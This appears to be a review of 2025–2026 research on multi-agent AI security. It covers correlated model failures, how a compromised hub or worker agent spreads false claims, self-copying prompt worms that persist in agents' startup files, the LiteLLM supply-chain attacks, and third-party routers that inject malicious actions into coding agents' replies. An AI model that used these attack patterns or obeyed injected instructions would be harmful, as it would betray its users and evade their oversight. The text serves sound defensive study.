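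When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, the measured correlation in the two leaderboards shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The result also depends on which models are included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed hardly correlated at all, and the correlation reappeared as they added models from other developers. The method infers difficulty from the answers, so without other models for comparison, a question that every OpenAI model gets wrong counts as hard. This makes monoculture hardest to detect when all the models analysed share the same errors. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of answers.

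The researchers still see evidence of some real monoculture in the Hugging Face data, where models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to their developers than to their skill at particular subjects. They couldn't tell whether the HELM data also showed monoculture. Tieman and Markou's baseline answers part of the objection because it accounts for wrong answers that many models are likely to choose, and they still found agreement above chance.

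For security, the objection is about why the models fail together and hardly changes how often they do. In the example, an operator who keeps the second model as a backup for the first will lose both on 41 questions out of 100, whatever the reason, and an attacker who can choose the questions will pick hard ones. The cause does affect the remedy. Buying a model from another family may help if the two fail together because they have a common ancestor, but not if the questions are simply hard for every current model.

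In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act almost like a single forecaster. But part of that correlation must come from the events' outcomes rather than from any flaw the models share. Two forecasters who always answer "about 50 percent" will have almost perfectly correlated errors, since both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't.

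Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, 179 questions had been open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards what the models would have said, but they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models' separate influence was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.36). The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than these models were and have little reason to copy them. Shared errors therefore may not always spread to the people downstream, but this result doesn't apply to pipelines in which software passes a model's output straight to the next component.

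### The case for monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) go further and argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They write mainly about hiring and mention computer security only in a footnote, so each of their arguments needs checking before anyone applies it to security compromises.

The best-known complaint about shared hiring algorithms is that an applicant the algorithm ranks low will be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues found some support for this in a simulation. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. With independent rankings, the figure would be about 0.3 percent. Hedden and Raghavan reply that interviews matter much less than jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people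 end up without one under either system, because a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next person on its list.

That reply applies only to fairness. It works because when one firm hires someone, the others choose from a different set of candidates. Attacks are not limited in this way, since a jailbreak that works on one product can still be tried on the next. Hedden and Raghavan accept the general point and give film awards as an example. Every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking could exclude more people there.

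Their discussion of gaming, meaning tricks that raise a score without improving the candidate, is closer to security. A single shared algorithm makes tricks more rewarding because the same trick works at every firm. With many algorithms, an applicant may still do well by picking one firm and learning to fool its algorithm. An attacker who needs to get into only one product will likewise look for the weakest one, so variety protects the group from a single attack but does not protect its weakest member.

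Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. They think perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm is that it may wrongly reject a good option, which nobody then tries, so the mistake goes uncorrected. They propose combining many algorithms into one that everyone uses. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a combined algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose slightly better people than separate algorithms did, and both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. They admit that combining algorithms this way may not be practical.

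Combining models also reduces accidental mistakes in AI pipelines, to the extent that the models make different ones. It doesn't protect against a compromise of the program that does the combining, because whoever controls that program controls every decision. The simulations don't include an attacker who tries to take control of it.

One of their points does favour monoculture on security grounds. They argue that discrimination is easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes every decision than when it emerges from the interaction of many. Similarly, a provider that repairs a backdoored encoder can reach all its customers with a single correction. If those customers used twenty unrelated encoders, no single backdoor would affect them all, but each provider would have to find and fix any backdoor in its own encoder.

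## Experiments on where a compromised agent sits in a network

In a team of AI agents, the damage one corrupted agent can do depends partly on its position. An agent that hands out tasks can mislead all the others directly, whereas one that only reports to a coordinator has to mislead the coordinator first. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure the effect of position by keeping the models fixed and moving the corrupted agent. They mostly compare three arrangements. In a star, all the other agents (the leaves) communicate only with a central hub. In a full mesh, every agent exchanges messages with every other agent, and in a chain, each agent passes its work to the next.

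### One false claim in a small team

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single false claim through teams of three or four agents built with six popular toolkits. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. An agent counted as adopting the claim if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. Even though the teams included agents whose job was to review the others' work, every agent adopted the claim with five of the toolkits, and 89 percent did with the sixth.

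Two of the toolkits, LangGraph and CrewAI, arrange their agents as a star. When the researchers planted the claim in the hub, it spread to the whole team in every run with both toolkits. When they planted it in a worker, the average infection rate was 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI.

The worker figures are oddly low. Each team had four agents, so a single worker that adopted the claim would already make 25 percent. Either the count leaves out the worker that received the claim, or in many runs that worker never repeated it. A LangGraph worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it, so part of the hub's advantage may come from always getting a turn. The researchers also wrote the claim into the agent's standing instructions, which is closer to a full takeover than to a misleading message from outside.

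A separate test used messages from outside the team. A bare false claim rarely affected the team's final product. The same claim presented as company policy or an urgent security fix corrupted the final product in 77 to 100 percent of runs with five of the toolkits, but in only 32 to 52 percent with CrewAI. LangGraph, which has the same star layout as CrewAI, had a rate of 98 percent or more. Teams with the same layout can therefore differ greatly in how their agents reuse what they are told.

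To describe the spread, Xie, Zhu and colleagues use a relative of the epidemic models. Write *s* for the chance that an agent holds the claim. After one more round, that chance becomes

(1 − *δ*)*s* + (1 − *s*) × [1 − the product of (1 − *βs*ⱼ) over every agent *j* whose messages it reads].

Here *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the claim, and *β* is the chance that a colleague who holds it passes it on. If *β* is 0.37 and an agent reads messages from two colleagues who hold the claim, the chance that neither passes it on is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40 percent, so the agent adopts the claim about 60 percent of the time. When few agents hold the claim, the formula reduces to the spectral threshold of the epidemic models.

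The researchers fitted the two numbers to teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They replaced the false claim with a meaningless codeword so that the claim's content couldn't affect the result. The fitted *δ* was never above 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the codeword. The fitted *β* was 0.37 in the mesh, 0.67 in the star and 0.92 in the chain, and the fitted curves lie close to the data.

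This test is weaker than it looks because each fit adjusts two numbers to match four data points. Each fit also gives every agent the same starting value, so it ignores where the codeword entered and can't confirm what the model implies about position. The fitted *β* varied between arrangements, but it should have been about the same in all of them if it described only how gullible the agents are. As with other one-way pipelines, the spectral threshold doesn't predict how far the codeword spreads in the chain, where it reached 92 percent of the agents.

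Xie, Zhu and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work builds on them. That is plausible, but their measure doesn't test this, because it counts the polluted rounds before a correction, which necessarily increase the later the correction comes.

### Tracing claims between agents

The same researchers built a defence that inspects messages without changing the arrangement of agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It accepts claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender for rewriting. It checks the remaining claims against a knowledge base or labels them as uncertain, depending on the setting.

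In tests on one chain, one mesh and one star, the fastest setting kept the false claim out of the final product in 89 percent of runs, and the strictest did so in 94 percent. These averages include bare claims, which seldom work anyway. Without them, the fastest setting averages about 86 percent. The weakest result was in the star, where the fastest setting kept out claims presented as policy in only 58 percent of runs.

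Asking agents to review their own messages before sending them worked in 32 percent of runs. Two other defences kept the claim out in more than three-quarters of runs, but largely by disrupting the work, since at most 16 percent of runs produced a clean, usable result.

When the system could flag false claims but not block them, it prevented infection in 3 percent of runs, about the same as with no defence. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) for each clean result, compared with 21,000 for the fastest. The inspecting layer reads and can rewrite every message, so an attacker who took it over would be in a better position than one who controlled the hub.

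### Why a hub persuades more

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, offer an explanation for the hub's advantage. They borrow a model that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. Each agent assigns a probability to every possible answer. Its belief after each round is a weighted average of three beliefs:

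new belief = *γ* × (its starting belief) + (1 − *γ*)*α* × (its last belief) + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) × (the average belief of the agents it hears from, weighted by trust).

A high *γ* means that the agent is attached to its starting view, and a high *α* means that it changes its mind slowly. Once beliefs stop changing, each agent holds a mixture of its starting view and its peers' average. The weight on the peers' average is

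*ψ* = (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) / (1 − (1 − *γ*)*α*).

Suppose there are six agents and *ψ* is one half. One is an attacker whose belief never changes. The five honest agents start with no belief in the attacker's false answer and trust everyone they hear from equally.

If the attacker is the hub of a star, the workers receive input only from the attacker, and each ends up giving the false answer a probability of 50 percent. In a full mesh, each honest agent receives input from five others, one of which is the attacker. The honest agents' final belief *x* in the false answer satisfies *x* = ½(⅕ + ⅘*x*), which gives 17 percent. If the attacker is a leaf of the star, the honest hub gets a fifth of its input from the attacker and ends at 12.5 percent. The other leaves receive the false answer only through the hub and end at 6.25 percent, so the average for the five honest agents is 7.5 percent.

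| Attacker's position | Average belief in the false answer (example) | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 50% | 0.65 |
| Full mesh | 17% | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 7.5% | 0.24 |

The last column comes from experiments with real language models. It measures something different from the example, so only the order of the rows is comparable. Abedini and colleagues prove that the mathematical model gives this order for any network of three or more agents, as long as honest agents give some weight to both their own starting views and their peers' views.

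The attacker received a randomly chosen wrong answer and instructions to keep defending it. Six agents discussed each question for ten rounds. The questions came from two sets of 100, one about common sense and the other about choosing software tools. The researchers repeated the test with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They used only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker, then measured how often an honest agent switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The hub was the best position for the attacker across the model families, though some models were much easier to mislead than others.

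The opinion model also fit the conversations well, accounting for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs across all ten rounds. It accounted for 77 to 97 percent of the variation in the last three rounds when fitted only to the first seven. These results give better support for using the model than the four-point fits above.

Adding honest agents therefore helps much less against a compromised hub. With equal trust, an attacker's influence in a mesh or on a leaf shrinks towards zero as the network grows, while a hub's influence on each worker stays at *ψ*. Tests with four to eight agents matched this prediction. Larger teams were generally harder to mislead, but the extra agents couldn't fully overcome the hub's advantage. In an extreme case of the model, where honest agents have no attachment to their starting views, a single agent that never changes its view brings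 all the others round to it from any position, and position affects only how long this takes.

Making agents more stubborn protects them but makes them less able to agree when they should. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried giving each agent a trust score for each other agent, based on ten practice questions with known answers. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, this cut attack success from 0.09 to 0.02. They then let the attacker answer the practice questions correctly and lie afterwards. Attack success rose to 0.95 because the other agents were instructed to follow any agent with a high score. Rescoring on a random fifth of the later questions reduced attack success to 0.15, which was still worse than having no trust scores.

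In theory, trust scores should do nothing against a corrupt hub, because its workers receive messages only from the hub. The published results average over all three positions, so they don't show whether this is true in practice.

### Ten thousand simulated agents

Classic results about hubs concern networks of thousands of nodes, and a team of six agents is too small to test them. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 agents to test attacks. The agents play the naming game, in which pairs meet repeatedly and each agent says one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. One word usually takes over, even though there is no reward for agreement across the whole population.

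Asking a live language model for every choice would cost too much at this scale, so the simulated agents use behaviour that an earlier study extracted from four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. That study described every possible memory to each model and recorded the probability of each word. By looking up these probabilities, the agents choose words much as the models would, but they can't notice that a partner is behaving strangely or discuss it with anyone.

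To simulate an attack, Passaro and colleagues started with a population that agreed on one word and added a committed group that always said the other. They searched for the smallest group that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median size of this group across the models and word pairs for two networks, one with large hubs and one in which agents have fairly similar numbers of links.

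| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

An attacker who can choose the hubs thus needs to take over only about a sixth as many agents as one who picks agents at random.

Most of this gap disappears when conversations are counted instead of agents. The simulation picks a random link and has the two agents it connects talk, so an agent with ten times as many links has ten times as many conversations. In the network with large hubs, the best-connected 2.5 percent of agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they fill about 16 percent of the places in conversations. That is the same share as 16 percent of agents chosen at random. The least-connected 35 percent, with four or five links each, fill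 between 16 and 17 percent. A similar calculation for the more even network gives about 13 percent in all three cases.

In this game, hubs seem to have little power beyond what they gain by taking part in more exchanges. Limiting how many exchanges any one agent can take part in would therefore reduce the hubs' advantage, and a defender wouldn't need to find out which agents are corrupt. The limit would also make the hubs less useful for honest work.

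Thresholds differed widely between models, which the medians don't show. When committed agents were placed at random in the network with large hubs, agents based on Llama abandoned the word they liked less when only 0.1 percent of the population was committed to the other, but they abandoned the word they preferred only at 26 percent. For some combinations of model and word, the committed group had to make up at least 95 percent of the population. A designer therefore can't predict the threshold from the network alone. Tests that let every agent meet every other can also overestimate the threshold for sparser networks, since for most of the models the fully connected populations were harder to overturn.

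### Prompts that copy themselves

The attackers in these experiments stay where the researchers put them. But a malicious prompt can also include an instruction to pass it on, which makes every agent that obeys a new source of the attack. An early demonstration, Morris II, spread such a prompt among simulated email assistants. According to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the demonstration used a simplified test environment, and the prompt never gained lasting control of an assistant and stopped spreading once the assistant retrieved other text.

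Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested the idea on isolated private networks running OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent program that had more than 40,000 active installations. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials with five models, and a prompt passed through as many as five agents in succession. For the prompt to spread, an agent had to save it in a file that the agent loads every time it starts, and had to share a channel or a source of add-ons with other agents.

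The spread weakened along the chain, mainly because language models reword what they pass on. Spread through shared add-ons was more reliable, with a success rate of 82 percent, and none of the models consistently resisted it. If an infected agent had a 63 percent chance of infecting each agent it met, one that met only two others would infect 1.26 of them on average, and the outbreak would grow. This estimate is probably too high for later steps, because the spread weakened along the chain. A setting in OpenClaw that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the controls needed to break the cycle turned on.

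In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) spread a prompt across three different agent frameworks in a chain of three steps, without adapting it to each one. No human had to act after the first agent read the text. They withheld the frameworks' names while the makers worked on repairs. They trace the problem to agents saving untrusted text, later reading it back as if it were their own notes, and then taking a consequential action. Their proposed defence interrupts this sequence. It blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated, and they prove that, under their assumptions, it stops a prompt from persistently spreading through saved files.

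The starting position matters less for these prompts, because a poorly connected agent can spread them by posting somewhere that many other agents read. The channel or add-on marketplace then acts as the hub, but a diagram of only the agents will leave it out. Both studies ran in controlled test environments, so they don't measure how far such a prompt would travel among agents belonging to thousands of different people.

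### The coordinator's two effects

Although hubs can be dangerous, a central coordinator can also catch mistakes. The most direct evidence for this comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which reported that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. The study compared 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and matched computing budgets, and involved no attacker. In the independent arrangement, a program joined the agents' answers together without comparing them.

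These two figures estimate how much extra work results from failures of coordination, based on the text that the agents produced. They don't count wrong answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues also measured failures at the task itself and found that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, so the arrangement made far less difference to the final results than the larger figures suggest.

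The benefit also depends on the task. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, they scored 50 percent lower than a single agent, and independent agents scored 70 percent lower. On a set of command-line tasks, teams with a coordinator scored 19 percent lower than a single agent, while independent agents scored slightly higher.

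A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains why checking should help. Suppose *n* agents each do part of a job, each errs independently with probability *p*, and one surviving error ruins the result. The job then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is never more than *n* times *p*. If a coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors, each part has a *p*(1 − *d*) chance of ruining the job. For five agents that each err 5 percent of the time, a coordinator that catches three-quarters of the errors lowers the job's failure rate from 22.6 percent to 6.1 percent.

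The paper cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures alongside its theorem, but they can't be the quantity the theorem describes unless the teams were large. Under the theorem, a job can fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent only if the team has at least 18 agents.

In the same example, suppose an attacker controls the coordinator for some share of jobs and ruins every one of those. The team with a coordinator still fails less often overall unless that share is above about 18 percent. This assumes that a hijacked job does no more harm than an honest mistake. If it does 100 times as much harm, the coordinator stops being worthwhile once an attacker controls it in about one job in 600. Whether to use a coordinator therefore depends heavily on what the agents can do. A much higher risk of compromise is acceptable for a coordinator that checks summaries than for one that can move money or delete files.

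The calculation is slightly biased against the coordinator, because every answer from the "independent" team also passes through a single program. An attacker who controls that program can alter the result just as easily. Removing the coordinator therefore eliminates its checking and may still leave a hub that an attacker can compromise.

### Getting from the edge to the centre

An attacker doesn't usually begin at the hub. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) first tried two known attacks that had succeeded 36.7 to 76.7 percent of the time against single agents that operate a computer. Neither succeeded against any of three multi-agent systems. In one of them, LangManus, the agent that browsed the web took in the harmful instruction, but the instruction never reached the agents that could act on it. Splitting the work had separated the agent exposed to outside content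 from the agents that could take dangerous actions.

The protection didn't last once the researchers tailored the attack to each system's structure, so that the instruction looked like an ordinary part of the work at every step. This version succeeded 40 to 78 percent of the time, with averages of 64 percent in stars and 51 percent in meshes across the models, systems and types of goal. Keeping the structure secret would not have helped much, since the researchers could reconstruct it quite accurately by asking questions through the public interface. A prototype defence that tracks how trustworthy each agent is, and restricts the less trusted ones, blocked 94.8 percent of the attacks.

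This result helps reconcile the advantage of hubs with the fact that most attacks arrive at the edge. Xie, Zhu and colleagues found that a false claim from a worker rarely got past the supervisor, but Liang and colleagues show that when an attack does, the coordinator passes it on as part of its normal work. An honest coordinator therefore helps block crude attacks but can still spread well-fitted ones.

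None of the experiments measured how likely an attacker is to capture each position, which a designer would need to know to rank the risks. In the experiments by Abedini and colleagues, the hub was 2.7 times as damaging as a leaf (0.65 compared with 0.24), so a leaf is the greater overall risk if an attacker is more than 2.7 times as likely to capture the leaf as the hub. The corresponding ratio is 6.3 for CrewAI and 10.3 for LangGraph. A leaf that constantly reads web pages could well be that much more exposed than a supervisor that never receives outside text.

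It is also unclear how much of a hub's influence comes from its links and how much from its authority. The supervisors in LangGraph and CrewAI have more links than their workers and also give them orders. In the networks of Abedini and colleagues, the hub was a peer with more links, and it misled the other agents less often. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute that gap to authority. A direct test would compare a hub that gives orders with one that only relays messages, using the same models and the same false claim.

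The teams of live agents were also small. They had at most eight members and usually worked for a few rounds on a question with a known answer, whereas about 1,200 agents exchanged messages in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. Large groups can form subgroups, bring in new members and keep notes for weeks, and a lookup table of word choices does none of this. The attackers in the experiments followed simple scripts. The one that Abedini and colleagues placed at the hub defended the same wrong answer to every worker. A cleverer hub could tell each worker something different, like the traitors in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, and workers who communicate only through the hub could not compare what they had heard.

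## Compromised gateways between applications and models

A corrupted agent can mislead its own team, but a gateway may carry the traffic of every team in a company. The gateway reads every message, holds the provider keys and can alter replies, so it is a chokepoint even if only a few programs connect to it directly.

The best-documented compromises involve LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets a program call more than 100 model services in a single format. Many companies run it on their own servers. By mid-2026 its container images had been downloaded more than 240 million times, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* LiteLLM keeps the keys for providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon in one database, so an intruder on a single server can steal them all, according to a Korean summary, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). In 2026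 attackers twice published LiteLLM releases containing code that stole credentials.

### March 2026: a tampered security scanner

LiteLLM's release system automatically ran Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. In March 2026 the system ran a version of Trivy that attackers had tampered with. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in their own set-up. They had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, so the system accepted the tampered one. All the steps of the release process shared one environment. The passwords for publishing LiteLLM were permanently available there, so the scanner could read them. The scanner in the earlier six-application example is in the same position.

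The attackers used the stolen passwords to upload two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24. The added code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI blocked the tainted versions after about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM asks anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems. The longer span looks like a precaution, since LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00.

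Companies that used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image specifies the exact version of every package it needs. People who had not chosen LiteLLM could still have received the tainted code if other software they installed depended on LiteLLM.

Some accounts give a different cause. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the compromise to dependency confusion, a trick that makes an installer fetch an attacker's package instead of the intended one. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, notes the disagreement and points to reports of a publishing token stolen through Trivy. The maintainers' explanation matches those reports, though they present it as their current understanding.

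### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written for LiteLLM, traces the October attack to May 27, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the keys they needed to revoke, but they never revoked the master key.

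On October 10, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the experimental system and found an access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The system needed a token only to propose code changes, but its token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave the attacker control of every project there. The attacker then collected the tokens of two engineers and credentials for several internal systems, looking mainly for keys to model providers.

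The attacker first tried to redirect the release system through the normal approval process. This failed because LiteLLM tightly restricted who could approve such a change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. Publishing a release normally also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another token to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate identities to leave fewer suspicious log entries.

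LiteLLM's own release process therefore built and signed the tainted version, 1.107.0. After March, the company had separated the steps of that process and begun signing its releases so that users could check where a release came from, but the tainted October release could pass that check.

| | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Tampered security scanner | Key exposed in May and never revoked |
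| Route to users | Direct upload with stolen passwords | LiteLLM's official release process |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official container images | Clean | Tainted for about 2 hours 34 minutes |

Published times for the October release differ mostly because of time zones. Jensen and Wang put it at about 4:40 a.m. Pacific time, and *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 13:39 to 15:23 German time for PyPI. Both agree with the Korean summary's 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Record's news report *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) rounds this window to about two hours. The container images stayed up until 14:20 UTC because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

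Accounts of the cause also changed. The Korean summary repeats an early theory that the attacker found the GitHub token in the logs of a LiteLLM server open to the internet. LiteLLM has since marked its early updates as partly inaccurate and identified Jensen and Wang's account as correct. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reported on October 23 that stolen GitHub tokens were used both to submit and to approve the release, which is consistent with both accounts.

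### What the stolen keys were for

The October malware affected more than the gateway. According to Martin's summary of *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, a technical analysis published by Microsoft (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Cornelißen, drawing on an analysis by the security firm SafeDep, says its targets included the provider keys in the gateway's database, cloud credentials and passwords saved in browsers. Calculating the malware's reach only from the gateway's links to applications would miss most of these effects.

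According to figures from the cloud security company Wiz, reported by Martin, people and automated systems downloaded the tainted package about 49,000 times. If all the downloads came from PyPI, they averaged about 470 a minute. The number of victims is unknown, since one company's systems may install the same package hundreds of times a day, and some of the machines that installed it may hold no useful secrets. As of October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

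About four and a half hours after the upload, Wiz saw the attacker trying stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models each account could use. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense. PyPI had blocked the package nearly three hours earlier. Blocking a package prevents new infections, but stolen keys keep working until their owners replace them.

Published accounts of both incidents describe stolen credentials, and those of the October incident also describe tools for running further code on infected machines. They don't describe anyone altering a model's replies. The attackers who took over LiteLLM seem to have valued the keys it held more than its position between applications and models.

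### Near misses and missing cases

The two incidents show that an attacker can get from a scanner, or from one forgotten key, to the machines of a gateway's users, but they don't show how often this happens. Thousands of strangers can examine a tainted public release, so it attracts attention, whereas a quiet intrusion into one company's gateway may never appear in a public report.

Near misses are even harder to count because most companies have no reason to report an attack that missed them. LiteLLM did report one. On May 11, 2026, attackers published tainted versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including one that the French AI company Mistral provides for calling its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the package.

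It is also hard to tell from flaws in gateway software how common compromise is. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let any user with a login make the gateway send its provider keys to a destination of the user's choice. The developers began releasing fixes on August 9, but outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone used the flaw before then. LiteLLM's website has 17 incident posts, most of them about ordinary faults. A competitor with no such posts may be safer or just less open. Estimating how common compromise is requires testing many gateways, including those that nobody suspects.

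### How many third-party routers tamper

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on routers that third parties operate as a service. They bought access to 28 routers through online shops and marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Some customers use such routers to reach models that aren't sold in their region.

According to Crosley, the researchers connected a coding agent to each router in a sealed-off environment and gave it realistic programming tasks. They carried out every action the routers returned and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also exposed planted credentials to the routers and could detect any later use of them.

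| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router put malicious code into replies | 1 | 8 |
| It hid the tampering until a trigger appeared | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 428 routers, or 2.1 percent, changed an agent's actions. The table doesn't show whether paid routers are safer, because one case among 28 paid routers is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 18 percent. The counts are minimums, since other routers may have had triggers that the test never set off. Of the two routers found to have triggers, one started tampering only after 50 requests, and the other tampered only when the agent was working without human approval on a Rust or Go programming project. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities,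 so the rate may not hold for large commercial gateways. The study didn't cover private corporate gateways.

A request can also pass through several routers. A small reseller may buy access from a larger one, which sends requests to a service such as OpenRouter, which forwards them to the company running the model. The customer chooses only the first router, but every router along the way can read and change the messages. If 2 percent of routers tamper and a request passes through four independent ones, there is about an 8 percent chance that at least one of them tampers.

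Liu and colleagues also showed how an honest router can expose its customers. They deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in online groups that router operators use, and strangers generated 100 million tokens with it. They also set up poorly protected relays as decoys. Other people's routing chains soon included the decoys, which processed about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so whoever controlled the relay could have changed them. The users could not have known that the relays were in the path, and a dependency map based on contracts or press releases wouldn't include them.

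### Whether coding agents resist tampering

In July 2026, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested how four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) respond when a router tampers with model replies. The researchers wrote 400 malicious actions, including commands that steal data and edits that introduce bugs. They inserted one action per run into recorded model replies for three real programming tasks, which gave 1,200 runs for each configuration. In the crudest version, the router replaced the whole reply. In subtler versions, it also rewrote the explanation to match the malicious action.

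Without extra protection, none of the agents blocked any inserted actions, even crude ones. Several stricter settings made no difference. Claude Code has a planning mode that should only read files, but it relies on instructing the model, and the router adds its action after the model has replied. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but that request goes through the same router. The researchers left out the setting in which a person approves each step, so the result doesn't show how often people would notice an inserted action.

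The agents also kept completing their normal work. With Claude Code, the share of tasks completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model it used. A developer who judged the agent by its results would have little reason to suspect anything.

The researchers then added two safeguards to Claude Code. A list of approved internet domains and software packages blocked 31 to 44 percent of the malicious actions. Reviewing models that the agent reached without using the router blocked 39 to 64 percent, depending on the model and the type of tampering, but 9 to 53 percent of the actions they blocked were harmless.

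A similar list worked much better for Liu and colleagues, stopping every attack in their main test and wrongly blocking 1 percent of harmless commands. Their attacks all fetched something from an unlisted domain or installed an unlisted package, which is what the list checks for. About 31 percent of the July actions wrote or edited files, where such a list has little to check. When Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about their list, the attacker got past it every time. The July figures are probably closer to what a careful attacker would face, although they come from only three tasks, with one run for each combination of task and malicious action.

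### An audit that found no injected code

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for wider problems in 20 relays (third-party routers) that sell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They sent the same requests to each relay and to the official services, then repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. They confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 replies about code and software installation.

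This is consistent with the April count. If 2.1 percent of routers tamper, a sample of 20 has about a 65 percent chance of containing none. The two studies also drew on different markets, since Wu and colleagues chose relays with English websites that accept credit cards or PayPal. Their test requests were separate and harmless, contained no secrets and led to no real actions, so they might not have triggered a router that acts only on long sessions or valuable credentials.

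The researchers did find that four relays in the first round returned requests to use a tool even though the instructions had forbidden tools. The tool was a dummy that the researchers never ran, and no relay returned such a request in the second round. The relays may have altered the instructions or translated them badly. Either way, an application can't rely on a gateway to pass on its restrictions and needs to enforce them itself.

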